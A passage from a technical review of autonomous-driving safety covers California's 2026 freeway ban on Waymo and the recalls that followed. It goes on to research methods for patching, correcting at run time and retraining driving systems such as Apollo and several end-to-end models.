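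California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars in the state, then barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated incursions into active work zones. Its spokesperson pointed out that these incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions of the spring, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action to the department. The company will have to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

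Waymo also stopped its freeway service in its other markets. It told Paoletto that it would keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. According to KQED, the California order covers testing as well as service, so it is unclear how much of that testing Waymo can do in the state.

On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently its entire driverless fleet. In unusual circumstances, these cars may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy. Its cars are staying off freeways in the meantime.

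It is unclear from the published accounts whether poor recognition or wrong priorities caused each of the autumn events. The June software may have failed to recognise some layouts of cones, or it may have recognised them and still ranked another hazard higher. It may also have prevented many incursions and missed these eleven. The remedy was not enough for driving at speed near road crews, but nobody outside Waymo can tell how much it helped without knowing how many closed lanes the cars met before and after June.

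### How far the restrictions are to blame

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written in June, Philip Koopman, who writes on autonomous vehicle safety, lists school buses, floods and construction zones as three cases in which Waymo applied a quick fix, kept driving and then had more incidents. He argues that the company should have taken its cars out of service after the first Phoenix event, on 11 April, and concludes that tactical restrictions are "hard to pull off in practice" because no operator can track every hazard in real time.

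The flood case supports him directly, since the restriction was in force when the Atlanta car drove into the water. His other two cases support him less. For the school buses, Waymo changed the software and refused to suspend service around schools, so the failure of that fix is weak evidence about restrictions. On the freeways, the reported incursions happened while Waymo was letting its cars use them, first before any restriction and then after it had relaxed one. It had replaced the restriction with better information about closures in May, and with new software by October. A complete freeway ban is simple to enforce and appears to have worked each time. Waymo's mistake was to lift the ban because it relied on measures that turned out to be too weak, which is more a problem with testing than with restriction.

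For some faults, the only practical restriction is to stop the service. On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The software may have dropped the stop command when the view was blocked, although the published accounts do not establish this. Police officers direct traffic wherever a signal fails or a crash blocks the road, so Waymo could not have marked those junctions on a map beforehand. It updated the software instead, finishing on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

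## Changing the driving strategy with run-time rules

A strategy patch changes the rules a car follows at junctions it handles badly, so it can keep driving through them instead of avoiding them as it would under an operating restriction. Engineers can write a patch without finding the faulty line of code, read it before release, and delete it if it does harm. The main published work on such patches covers μDrive, a rule language, and FixDrive, a system that writes rules in it, both built for Baidu's Apollo.

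### How a μDrive rule changes the planner

*μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule language designed for passengers who want more say in how their car drives, such as a nervous rider who prefers lower speeds at night. Every rule has a name, a trigger and at least one action, and may have conditions and an exit event. The trigger is an event, such as the car detecting a pedestrian or starting to change lanes. Any conditions must all be true when that event occurs. The actions then set planner values, which usually stay in force until the exit event.

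Wang and colleagues modelled these rules on IFTTT, a service that links apps with rules of the form "if this, then that". An IFTTT rule acts once, for example by sending an email. But a μDrive action has to last longer, because a pedestrian near the road is still a hazard after the first planning step.

One rule from their tests slows the car before junctions, following advice in California's driver handbook to be ready to stop there:

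| Part of the rule | Content | Effect in Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The car approaches a junction | μDrive checks the condition |
| Condition | There is a junction ahead | Both actions start |
| First action | `prep_dist(100)` | The planner's preparation distance becomes 100 metres |
| Second action | `expect_speed(15)` | The planner's expected speed becomes 15 km/h |
| Exit event | The car enters the junction | Both actions end |

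μDrive divides a junction into a preparation phase and a passage phase, and this rule changes only the first. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 3 metres from 15 km/h, so the rule leaves much more room for a late reaction to a red light. It also costs time. The last 100 metres take 24 seconds at 15 km/h, compared with about 7 seconds at 50 km/h, and the car loses that time at every junction, even on green. An engineer could avoid this with a condition on the colour of the light, at the price of relying on perception.

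Other actions set the distance to the car in front, the gap for yielding, the sideways clearance from parked vehicles or whether the car may borrow a neighbouring lane. Some trigger a manoeuvre, such as pulling over. A few could cause violations themselves, including one that switches compliance with traffic signs on or off. Developers who use μDrive for repairs would probably want to remove that one.

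The original Apollo did not let anyone change these settings in response to events. If its default cruising speed was 30 km/h, it planned for 30 km/h even in thick fog. Wang and colleagues added a parser that converts rules into settings and an interface that passes those settings to the planner. The planner uses distance settings in its own calculations. For speed actions, however, the interface adjusts the path after the planner has produced it, so this part of μDrive is close to trajectory correction.

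The rules also need information that Apollo does not always have. Apollo has no weather detection, so Wang and colleagues added an input for weather data. It also cannot recognise a traffic jam at the next junction, so they rely on a person in the car to notice the jam and give a command.

When two rules conflict, the stricter one has no automatic priority. If an active rule sets the maximum speed to 40 km/h and a second would set it to 30, μDrive rejects the second. If both trigger at the same moment, either may take effect. A 40 km/h rule for narrow streets could therefore block a 30 km/h rule for fog. Engineers can write conditions that never overlap, but this gets harder with each patch they add. A direct command from the driver overrides any conflicting active rule.

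### Tests of hand-written rules

Wang and colleagues replayed simulated scenarios in which Apollo had broken Chinese traffic regulations, running each one 20 times. μDrive prevented violations of ten of the 16 clauses they list. The other six required functions that the simulated car lacked, such as fog lights. In the ten scenarios they report in detail, Apollo alone complied in 0% to 40% of the runs, depending on the scenario, and Apollo with μDrive complied in every run.

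These results show that changing the planner's settings can prevent many violations when somebody already knows what went wrong. People wrote the rules after seeing the violations, and in some situations they also gave the car commands during the drive, such as to stop before a jammed junction or to yield while turning. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to give such commands, so part of the 100% figure would not apply to it.

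Complying with one clause sometimes reduced the margin on another. In a scenario where Apollo entered a junction on amber, μDrive raised the robustness scores for the amber and red clauses from 0 to 0.5, but the score for the green-light clause fell from 10.7 to 2.0. Wang and colleagues attribute such decreases to the 15 km/h approach speed.

μDrive adds little overhead. It took 3.21 milliseconds to parse one rule with three conditions or actions and 25.02 milliseconds to parse 20 such rules, and the parsing ran separately from Apollo's own work. Most actions took effect in the next planning cycle, about 100 milliseconds later, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Lane changes took about a second to take effect, or 14 metres at the same speed, because Apollo had to calculate a new route first. This delay is acceptable for a planned change of strategy but too long for a last-moment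 swerve.

### How FixDrive turns a log into a rule

An engineer writing rules by hand must study each violation and decide which settings to change. FixDrive, which Sun and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in 2025, automates this work with a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text.

FixDrive first converts the log of the bad drive into a trace, a sequence of scenes with about 100 time steps per second of driving. Each scene records only the variables that matter to the specification, such as the car's speed, the state of the traffic light or whether a junction is within a given distance.

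It then searches the trace for two moments, the violation and the near miss before it. Let φ be the specification, πᵏ the trace up to time step k, and ρ the robustness score. With a threshold δ that the user chooses, the two moments are:

violation = the smallest k for which ρ(φ, πᵏ) ≤ 0

near miss = the smallest k for which ρ(φ, πᵏ) ≤ δ

Suppose the speed must stay below 60 km/h and the car accelerates steadily to 90. With a threshold of 5, the near miss occurs at 55 km/h, where the margin has shrunk to 5, and the violation occurs at 60 km/h, where the margin is zero. Accelerating further to 90 does not affect when either one occurs.

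The near miss matters because it can show the situation while the car still has time to act differently. Sun and colleagues tried seven thresholds between 1 and 30 on eight violations, with up to ten queries to the language model for each. Only a threshold of 15 led to a working repair for all eight. One violation was a collision in which the car turned across the path of traffic going straight. With a threshold below 10, the car was already in the other vehicles' way at the near-miss moment, while with a threshold of 20 it had not yet begun to turn, so there was no sign of the problem.

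Sun and colleagues chose 15 using the same eight scenarios they used for their main results, so it may work less well in others. Its unit also depends on the specification, so it means 15 km/h under a speed limit but 15 metres under the rule against collisions.

FixDrive next takes a picture of Apollo's display at each of the two moments. The display shows the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians from above, with their distances, speeds and predicted paths. It also shows the detected colour of the traffic light and the planner's current decisions. FixDrive sends the model both pictures with a prompt to act as a driver. The prompt explains the display and includes the weather, the wording of the broken rule, the time between the two pictures and Apollo's default settings, such as a maximum planning speed of 72 km/h.

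The pictures helped a good deal. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with written descriptions, the share of working repairs fell in seven of the eight scenarios, in one case from 100% to 15%. But the display shows only what Apollo has detected. If its perception software missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian wouldn't appear in the pictures given to the language model either.

The model, GPT-4 Turbo, returns its suggestion in a fixed format that guarantees valid μDrive syntax, so Apollo can load the rule. The rule may still not make sense, so FixDrive has to test it by replaying the scenario in Apollo's simulator.

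One successful repair for the collision during the turn consisted of two rules. The first applied whenever a vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. It set the following distance to 10 metres, the yielding distance to 15 and the overtaking distance to 20, and also changed how the car stopped and slowed for obstacles. Apollo had wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would stay out of its path, but with the new settings it yielded despite this prediction. The second rule made the car stop 5 metres short of a red light. The collision had happened on green, so this rule seems unrelated to it. The rule may be harmless, but an engineer would still have to check it.

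### Results on eight violations

Sun and colleagues asked the model for 20 repairs per violation and tested each one in simulation. They also ran the scenarios with unmodified Apollo and with REDriver, an earlier system that corrects planned trajectories during the drive.

| What the car did wrong | FixDrive suggestions that worked | Runs that passed with REDriver | Runs that passed with Apollo alone |
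|---|---|---|---|
| S1: turned on green without yielding and crashed | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| S2: turned left at a stop sign without yielding and crashed | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| S3: entered a junction on amber | 45% | 60% | 20% |
| S4: entered a junction on red | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| S5: stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| S6: drove faster than 30 km/h in fog or rain | 100% | 100% | 0% |
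| S7: entered a congested junction | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| S8: got stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The bad-weather violation was probably easy to fix because one setting, the maximum speed, corresponds directly to the law. The model succeeded every time on that violation, even without pictures. Getting past a stationary vehicle involves several settings at once, and only three of the 20 suggestions worked.

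FixDrive's reported pass rate is 100% in every scenario, but Sun and colleagues calculated it only from repairs already selected as successful, whereas REDriver's figures include its failures. A FixDrive suggestion chosen at random would have had a 45% chance of solving the amber-light scenario, where REDriver passed 60% of its runs, and a 20% chance of solving the fast-lane scenario, where REDriver passed all of them. FixDrive would still have done better than REDriver in five of the eight scenarios.

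Selecting repairs is a legitimate part of the method, since a developer can discard bad suggestions before any car receives them, whereas REDriver has to produce its correction during the drive. But Sun and colleagues selected and scored the repairs on the same scenarios, so the 100% figure does not show whether a repair that works when the oncoming car is travelling at 40 km/h would also work at 55 km/h.

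In the red-light scenario, S4, FixDrive raised the robustness score for the red-light clause from 0.0 to 0.5, which turned a violation into compliance. The score for the green-light clause fell from 4.7 to 2.84, while with REDriver it rose to 11.52. With FixDrive, the car complied with both clauses but had less margin on green than before, which a pass/fail check would not have shown.

Each suggestion cost about $0.08 in language model fees, and the analysis took 3.5 to 12 minutes on a desktop computer. FixDrive spent nearly all of that time building the trace and finding the two moments, which it has to do only once per violation. Each further suggestion takes 9 to 23 seconds. At a success rate of 15%, a developer would need about seven suggestions on average to get one that works, costing roughly 50 cents. The published times do not include testing the suggestions in simulation, which is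 likely to take longer.

### Effects on ordinary driving

A repair could prevent the original violation but make the car drive worse in other situations. To check for this, Sun and colleagues applied the 22 different repairs from the eight scenarios to 269 official Apollo scenarios on three maps. The Apollo scenarios cover everyday city driving, such as lane changes, U-turns and yielding to pedestrians.

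Apollo alone completed 244 of the 269 journeys and had nine accidents. With the repairs, it completed 253, including the original 244, and had eight accidents. It completed some of the extra journeys because a longer following distance left it enough room to pull out around a stationary vehicle. In the remaining accidents, other road users hit the car, typically from behind after it had stopped at its destination.

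The repairs also changed how the car drove on journeys it could already complete. Its average speed rose by 10% to 14%, depending on the map, and its peak acceleration by 11% to 22%. It spent less time standing still, and its closest distance to an obstacle grew slightly. Sun and colleagues interpret this as smoother driving, and explain that the car went faster only when nobody was nearby. The harder acceleration might bother passengers, though. The changes are also surprisingly broad for repairs to eight specific violations, perhaps because some of the rules use a special trigger, "always", which keeps them loaded for the whole journey, so only their conditions limit when they apply.

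These results are good evidence that the repairs did not stop the car from finishing journeys or make it crash more often. They are much weaker evidence that the patched car obeyed the law, because Sun and colleagues did not report compliance with the full set of traffic regulations in the 269 scenarios. A patched car that crossed a stop line on amber and then reached its destination safely would count as a success. The authors had formal versions of many of these regulations, so they could have checked the same drives against them.

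All the FixDrive experiments used one driving stack and its own simulation tools. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2024, and current models would probably write better rules. That could raise the low success rates, but it would not change what the planner allows a rule to do.

### Faults that planner settings cannot fix

A μDrive rule can only use the settings and manoeuvres that the planner offers. For example, Sun and colleagues note that FixDrive may correctly suggest overtaking, but Apollo may still not overtake because its built-in logic is too cautious.

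*SafePlanner* (2026) gives some idea of how common such faults are. Its researchers ran 20,635 simulated test cases on the planner of an older version, Apollo 7.0, and found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour, which they traced to 15 distinct faults. They marked only four as fixable, all at least partly configuration errors. Those four accounted for 186 of the 520 cases, or 36%.

One of the four prevented the car from reaching a lane on the other side of the road. Before a lane change, Apollo checks the distance between the centres of the two lanes. The lanes were 3.5 metres wide and the setting allowed an extra 0.3 metres, so the limit was 3.8 metres. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so Apollo did not plan the change, and the car missed its destination. Raising the allowance by 10 centimetres would have permitted the lane change.

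Another fault left the car standing behind a stationary vehicle near a junction, where Apollo forbids all lane changes. According to its documentation, Apollo should find a new route after a long wait, but the code for this was missing, so changing a setting could not make it do so. In a third case, the car hit a stopped vehicle even though its maximum braking was strong enough to avoid the collision, because the part of the planner that smooths the path for comfort prevented it from braking that hard.

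The count may understate what μDrive can do, because μDrive adds commands that Apollo lacked, including a direct command to change lanes. It still suggests that developers would have to change the planner's code to fix many of its faults. The study covers only the planner, so the count excludes any perception errors.

### From fixed settings to revised code

Song, Xue and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to Autoware, an open driving stack like Apollo, in *Autoware.Flex*. Their system uses a language model to translate a passenger's request into a change to one named setting, such as whether the car may use the opposite lane. They tested it in a simulator and on a real vehicle.

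FixDrive tests a rule before the drive, but Autoware.Flex checks each request against the car's current situation. For example, it could block a lane change above 70 km/h. It also ignores any request that matches no approved rule, and a timer later restores the default settings. The timer would be little use for a lasting repair, but checking current speed and surroundings could also limit the harm from a bad patch.

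Two systems from November 2026 go further. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies run-time changes to end-to-end models, which lack adjustable planner settings. It leaves the trained driving model unchanged and adds separate programs, called skills, for tasks such as merging, passing an obstacle or obeying a signal. A skill can take over part of the driving. During a merge, for instance, the skill may control the speed while the model continues to steer. Before the skill hands back control of the speed, it lets the model drive for a short trial and resumes control if the model cannot continue.

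After a set of test drives, coding agents read the records and revise the skills and the rules that coordinate them. Huang and colleagues tested the results on 36 simulated routes kept out of this process, using a driving score that combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. One driving model, AutoMoT, scored 25 out of 100 alone and 36 with the first version of the added software. Two rounds of revision raised its score to 44 and then 52 without changing the weights of any trained network. A second model, SimLingo, scored 22 alone and 36 with the first version, and the same revisions raised its score to 39 and then 47.

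The added skills improved the success rate much more than a final safety check did. AutoMoT alone succeeded on 39 of 62 routes. With added perception and a filter that could brake or limit its speed, it succeeded on 41, and with the full system, on 60. This comparison somewhat favors the full system because the routes came from a benchmark that Huang and colleagues had used during development. They also ran each version only once and have tested the system only in simulation.

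ROSE-Drive revises program code, so it can add abilities that no existing setting provides, but its revisions are harder to review. An engineer can read a ten-line μDrive rule in a minute, but a revised program for merging into traffic takes far longer to check, and an error in it could affect every merge.

*REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules short but lets the system add new ones while it is in use. The planner first looks for a stored rule that fits the current scene. If it finds none, a language model proposes one, such as slowing down when the time to a possible collision falls below some value. A separate trained model then predicts the next few moments of driving under that rule. If the prediction meets the safety conditions, the system stores the rule and can use it again without calling the language model. When several stored rules apply, the planner combines their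 recommendations, whereas μDrive rejects the later ones.

Cui and colleagues report more than 98% compliance and almost 50% fewer collisions on simulated and real-world benchmarks, with planning times between 1.9 and 4.6 milliseconds. The rules choose among only five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The safety check depends on the trained model's predictions, so a bad rule can pass if the prediction is wrong. The system as described adds rules but never removes them. A developer that used the system in a taxi fleet would have to keep testing after release, because the cars would soon be driving with rules that were not in the version the developer had approved.

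## Correcting planned trajectories at run time

A pure end-to-end model has no planner settings to patch, but its developer can check each path the model produces and alter it before the car follows it. Modular stacks can use the same kind of correction. The developer doesn't need to know why the system misbehaves, because the check concerns only what the car is about to do.

### How REDriver alters a plan

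*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker that sits between Apollo's planning and control modules. Apollo's planner sends a list of waypoints, each with a time, position, speed, acceleration and steering angle. REDriver intercepts the list and combines it with Apollo's forecast of traffic lights and other road users. The resulting trace is like the one FixDrive takes from a log, but it covers the next few seconds instead of a past drive. REDriver then calculates the robustness of this trace against a specification.

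In one worked example, the car is 44 metres from a stop line, and the forecast has the light turning from green to amber and then red:

| Time from now | Forecast light | Planned distance to the line | Robustness of the trace so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Green | 44 m | 42 |
| 2 s | Amber | 30.66 m | 28.66 |
| 4 s | Amber | 19.17 m | 17.17 |
| 6 s | Amber | 8.15 m | 6.15 |
| 8 s | Red | −0.75 m | 0 |

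In every row except the last, the score is the distance to the line minus two metres, because the red-light rule starts to apply two metres before the line. At eight seconds the car would be past the line on red, which violates the rule.

REDriver looks for the earliest time step at which the score falls to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10, that is the step at six seconds. It then calculates the gradient of the score for each variable at that step, meaning how much the score would change if the variable changed slightly. Robustness uses minimums and maximums, which are hard to differentiate, so REDriver replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation and treats the minimum in the same way:

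smooth max(x₁, …, xₘ) = (1/a) × ln(e^(a·x₁) + … + e^(a·xₘ)), with a = 10

Among the variables the car can control, REDriver changes the one with the steepest gradient. The colour of the light is therefore not an option. In the example, the gradient for speed is almost zero, while the distances to the stop line and to the junction have gradients of 0.5 each. The size of the change follows from the gap to the threshold:

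change = (threshold − score) / gradient = (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres

REDriver moves the six-second waypoint back by 7.7 metres. This increases both distances, so the score rises by the full 7.7, to 13.85. If a change of this size would lower the score, REDriver keeps halving it until the score improves.

The other waypoints stay where they were. If the car followed the altered plan to the end, it would cover 16.6 metres in the last two seconds and still cross on red. The method works only because Apollo keeps issuing new plans and REDriver checks each one. Sun and colleagues treat the planner as a black box and do not model how position, speed and steering depend on one another. This keeps the calculation short, but the car may be physically unable to follow the altered plan.

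### REDriver's results and its dependence on forecasts

Sun and colleagues ran three junction scenarios 100 times at each of 13 thresholds. The scores were on a smaller scale than in the example, and many lawful plans scored exactly 1. A threshold of 0.6 raised the number of lawful runs from 40 to 98 in the first scenario and from 18 to 91 in the second. In the third, a T-junction with heavy traffic, the number rose only from 45 to 55 because Apollo sometimes issued a stop command there, which overrides any planned path.

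In the first two scenarios, Apollo had often failed by stopping at green lights when it had room to pass. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the car drive on, and the average journey in the first scenario fell from 71 to 45 seconds.

With a threshold of 0.6, REDriver altered 3% to 8% of plans. With a threshold of 1.0 or more, it altered 17% to 52%, including many that were already lawful, and the number of lawful runs in the second scenario fell back to 35 or fewer. The check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 17 centimetres.

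Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, later tested REDriver on 220 short simulated routes with a wider range of hazards. Apollo alone completed 12.7% of them without a violation. REDriver more than doubled this to 30.5%, but most routes still failed.

REDriver cannot correct a decision based on a wrong prediction about another car, because it scores the plan against that same prediction. Suppose Apollo starts to turn left and predicts that an oncoming car will wait. In the trace the two cars stay well apart, so the score stays high and REDriver changes nothing. By the time Apollo corrects its prediction, its car may already be in the other lane, and REDriver's adjustments average less than a metre. This is why REDriver failed every run of the turning collision that FixDrive could patch. A higher threshold leaves some room for small prediction errors, such as a pedestrian walking slightly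 faster than expected, but it does not help when the other car does something entirely different from what Apollo predicted.

### Repairs that come with a guarantee

In *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) replace the end of a faulty plan instead of moving one waypoint, and check the result before the car receives it. Their method starts with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true.

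One of their rules requires a car to stand behind a stop line for three seconds before crossing it. Over the few seconds of a plan, the car obeys the rule if any one of five statements holds. For example, the car may stay behind the line throughout, or it may already have waited long enough. The solver first tries the statement that seems easiest to make true, based on its robustness. In one case that statement concerned the past, which no manoeuvre could change, so the solver rejected it and kept the car behind the line instead.

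The method then works out how late the car could act. In this case, the original plan broke the rule after 3.0 seconds, and the car could start braking as late as 2.4 seconds into the plan, so the method kept everything before that point. Reachability analysis then calculates a region containing every position and speed the car could reach from there without colliding or violating the chosen statement. If the region is empty, the solver tries another combination. Otherwise, an optimiser finds a smooth path inside it. An exact region would take too long to calculate, so the method uses one slightly too large and tests the finished path against the rule.

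Because of this last test, every path the method releases obeys the formal rule if several assumptions hold. The formula must capture the law correctly, the car must move as a simplified model predicts, and the part of the original plan that the method keeps must already be safe. Perception and the forecasts of other traffic must also be right. In their simulator tests, Lin and colleagues assumed that every other vehicle would keep its current acceleration, so a driver who braked suddenly could invalidate the guarantee.

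The method is also not guaranteed to find a lawful path when one exists. In tests on recorded German traffic, it repaired 98.5% of plans that broke safe-distance and speed rules, 98.9% of those that broke the stop-line rule and 75% of those that broke a right-of-way rule. Two methods that replanned the whole path repaired 67% to 70% of the plans that broke the stop-line rule and about a third of those that broke the right-of-way rule. Some failures were unavoidable because the recorded car was already in a position from which it could not comply. In these cases the vehicle needs a separate fallback, such as a verified plan for a safe stop.

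A repair took 114 milliseconds on average on a server processor, and more than 96% took less than 200, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. The method is slower than REDriver but fast enough when a violation is two or three seconds ahead. Lin and colleagues also tested it on a Volkswagen van whose planner took no account of formal traffic rules. The van stopped at a marked line, but for about five seconds instead of three, because the sensor software was slowing down its computer.

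### Checking end-to-end models

REDriver and the satisfiability method both rely on forecasts from other parts of the driving system. An end-to-end model may output only a path, so the checker needs its own source of information about the road.

Argus uses a separate trained network to build an overhead view from the car's cameras, and projects the motion of everything in that view three seconds ahead. It takes over from the end-to-end model when most of its latest five checks show a coming collision or a missed stop signal, or when the car has been stuck for some time. A rule-based driver then keeps its distance from other traffic and steers around obstacles. The end-to-end model gets control back after 20 clear checks in a row.

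Wang and colleagues added Argus to three end-to-end models, TCP, UniAD and VAD. On 220 short routes, the models completed 14% to 17% without a violation on their own and 33% to 40% with Argus. Even with Argus, no model completed any of 20 longer routes without a violation. Across all the tests, Argus prevented 64% of violations. It stepped in before 94% of the violations it should have caught, but more than a third of its takeovers were unnecessary. Each check took about 365 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent building the overhead view. Argus's rule-based driver assumes braking at 20 m/s², roughly twice what an ordinary car can achieve on a dry road, so a real vehicle would need more cautious settings.

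An unnecessary takeover may leave a car standing in traffic. *AutoAgent0* (2026) shows how much this matters. Its developers left an end-to-end model called SparseDriveV2 unchanged and added run-time components one at a time, on simulated routes with rare hazards:

| Added to the model | Successful routes | Collisions per route | Requests for a recovery manoeuvre per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 0.445 | None possible |
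| A rule-based check of each path | 60.0% | 0.095 | Not available |
| The check and better perception | 74.0% | 0.050 | 54 |
| The check, better perception and recovery planning | 83.4% | 0.145 | 20 |

The check alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the success rate fell because the car often had no acceptable path left. Recovery planning gives the car other options by having a vision-language model choose a manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle. The car carries out the manoeuvre only if the path passes the same check. More cars reached their destinations this way, but collisions nearly tripled from their lowest level because the cars were moving again. Simpler additions did worse. For example, braking whenever the car got too close to something lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6% in a related test.

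The vision-language model takes seconds to produce a decision, which is fast enough for a car waiting behind a parked lorry but too slow for one about to hit a pedestrian. Perfect information about the scene raised the success rate to 90.3%, so perception was the main remaining limit. The developers did not retrain the driving model, but they did train new detectors for pedestrians and stationary obstacles.

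Some newer end-to-end models describe an intended manoeuvre in words before they produce a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents a monitor that compares the description with the path. The monitor could flag a path that continues through a junction when the described manoeuvre is to stop, but it would miss a dangerous path that matches a dangerous description.

### ADReFT, a trained corrector

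ADReFT learns both when to intervene and how strongly. One part of its network estimates how dangerous the current situation is, given the driving system's latest decision. A second part picks a level of throttle or braking, but ADReFT cannot steer. It replaces the original command only if the danger score is above a threshold and its own choice is more cautious.

Cheng and colleagues first trained the network on recorded simulator runs. They labelled a moment as dangerous if it came in the three seconds before a collision or if the car was less than a metre from an obstacle, and they set full braking as the right response. The resulting network braked too hard, so they retrained the second part by trial and error. It gained reward for staying close to the original command, especially in safe situations, and lost ten points for a violation.

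The tests of ADReFT used 400 collision cases and 400 successful ones, split equally between Roach, an end-to-end system, and Pylot, a modular one. The simulator gave both systems perfect perception.

| | Roach | Pylot |
|---|---|---|
| Collision cases repaired | 90.5% | 78.5% |
| Successful cases that ADReFT turned into violations | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Net improvement | 85% | 76% |

Cheng and colleagues report the net figures in their summary as the share of collisions repaired. ADReFT prevented 181 of Roach's 200 collisions and caused violations in 11 of its 200 successful cases. For Pylot, it prevented 157 collisions and caused violations in five successful cases. A simpler corrector, which followed a fixed rule based on the time left before a collision, repaired only 58% of Roach's collisions and 42% of Pylot's, but caused violations in fewer successful cases (3% and 1.5%, respectively).

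The net figures depend on the test set having equal numbers of collision and successful cases. At the same rates, ADReFT would cause as many violations as it prevented once Roach had about 16 successful drives for every collision, or Pylot about 31. On real roads, successful drives outnumber collisions by far more than that. The harm per drive would probably also be much smaller, because the successful test cases came from situations that often lead to crashes, such as left turns and motorway merges. But a developer would have to measure it on ordinary driving before release. ADReFT could cause such harm because only 52% to 55% of the moments it flagged as dangerous were labelled dangerous.

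ADReFT takes only 3.4 milliseconds per frame, but it is a learned component and depends on the collisions it was trained on. If a fleet starts to crash in a new way, or a new version of the driving model makes different mistakes, engineers may have to collect new cases and retrain ADReFT. As with any retraining, the new weights may handle some old cases worse.

### Last resort or hidden fault

The argument for run-time correction is that it can guard against failures nobody has found yet. Developers can patch or retrain only against known problems, but a run-time checker can stop a car from crossing on red whatever caused the bad plan, even if nobody understands the model. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that most published end-to-end systems offer better test results instead of formal guarantees, and predicts that practical systems will need run-time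 mechanisms to monitor or constrain them.

However, a last-moment check can catch only violations of the rules it contains. A safe lane change can still make the car miss its exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulated motorway tests in which conventional safety checks did not detect faulty high-level commands of this sort.

The main objection is that frequent correction hides a fault in the planner. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulator tests, the original planner kept producing trajectories that would have broken the stop-line rule, and the repair method kept correcting them, so anyone watching only the car would have seen a lawful stop. Even with all its components, AutoAgent0 needed a recovery manoeuvre about every 50 metres, which suggests that the driving model was poorly suited to those routes.

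If a hypothetical planner breaks a rule at one junction in 1,000 and a checker corrects 99% of these violations, the fleet commits one violation per 100,000 junctions. If a software update makes the planner ten times worse, the fleet commits one per 10,000, which may still be too few to notice for weeks. The checker may also correct fewer than 99% of violations, because a checker that shares the planner's perception or forecasts is most likely to fail in the same situations as the planner.

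This is a good reason to measure corrections, but not to remove the checker. A developer can record each original path next to the corrected one and score both. A rise in corrections would then count as a defect even if no car had broken a rule. The records could also help correct the model itself, and AutoAgent0's developers propose training driving models on data from its interventions.

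## Retraining the learned components

A log of run-time corrections shows where a driving model goes wrong, but the model will keep making the same mistakes until its developer changes its weights. To change them, the developer needs examples of good driving as well as a record of bad driving.

### From a failure to new weights

Recent methods differ in their details but follow much the same procedure:

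1. Collect failures by running the current model in closed-loop simulation or searching the fleet's logs.
2. Go back from each failure to the last moments at which the car could still have avoided it.
3. Obtain correct behaviour for those moments from a person, a program or a search.
4. Mix the new examples with old training data, so that the model keeps practising what it already does well.
5. Train the model on the mixture.
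6. Test the new model in closed loop, collect its remaining failures and repeat.

Step 2 is included because a model learns very little from the moment of the crash. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary van. In the last 0.4 seconds the van is less than 6 metres away, and even hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 12 metres to stop the car. "Brake now" is a correct label for that moment, but a model that learned it perfectly would still hit the van. The mistake that matters comes earlier, when the car still has room to stop. Two seconds before impact, for example, the van is 28 metres away.

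In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the chance to recover disappears. They took simulated drives that ended in collisions and checked whether an expert driving program could still find a plan that avoided the crash. It found one in 95.4% of the moments between 1.6 and 2.0 seconds before the collision, but in only 58.0% of those in the last 0.4 seconds. Training only on the recoveries that followed each failure, without the examples from before it, lowered the model's success rate by 5.6 percentage points.

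An intervention can also come too early, before the model has made a mistake. Zhong and colleagues compared their method with one that intervened sooner and more often. The second method collected about three times as many examples but produced a weaker model, probably because many of the examples came from situations that were not yet dangerous.

Ordinary training data cannot fill this gap, since expert drivers seldom get into such trouble. In one simulated scene, SimLingo, an end-to-end model in the ROSE-Drive tests, kept accelerating into a junction while a fire engine was visibly crossing it. This was probably because its training data consisted mainly of junctions the expert had crossed without difficulty.

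Researchers have not settled how much old data to mix with new examples when retraining. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, tried several proportions and got the best results when 20% of the examples were new and the worst when all of them were. Zhong and colleagues started from the same model and reached about the same final score with 70% new examples. The best proportion presumably depends on how varied the new examples are, so a developer would have to find it by testing.

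### Where the correct behaviour comes from

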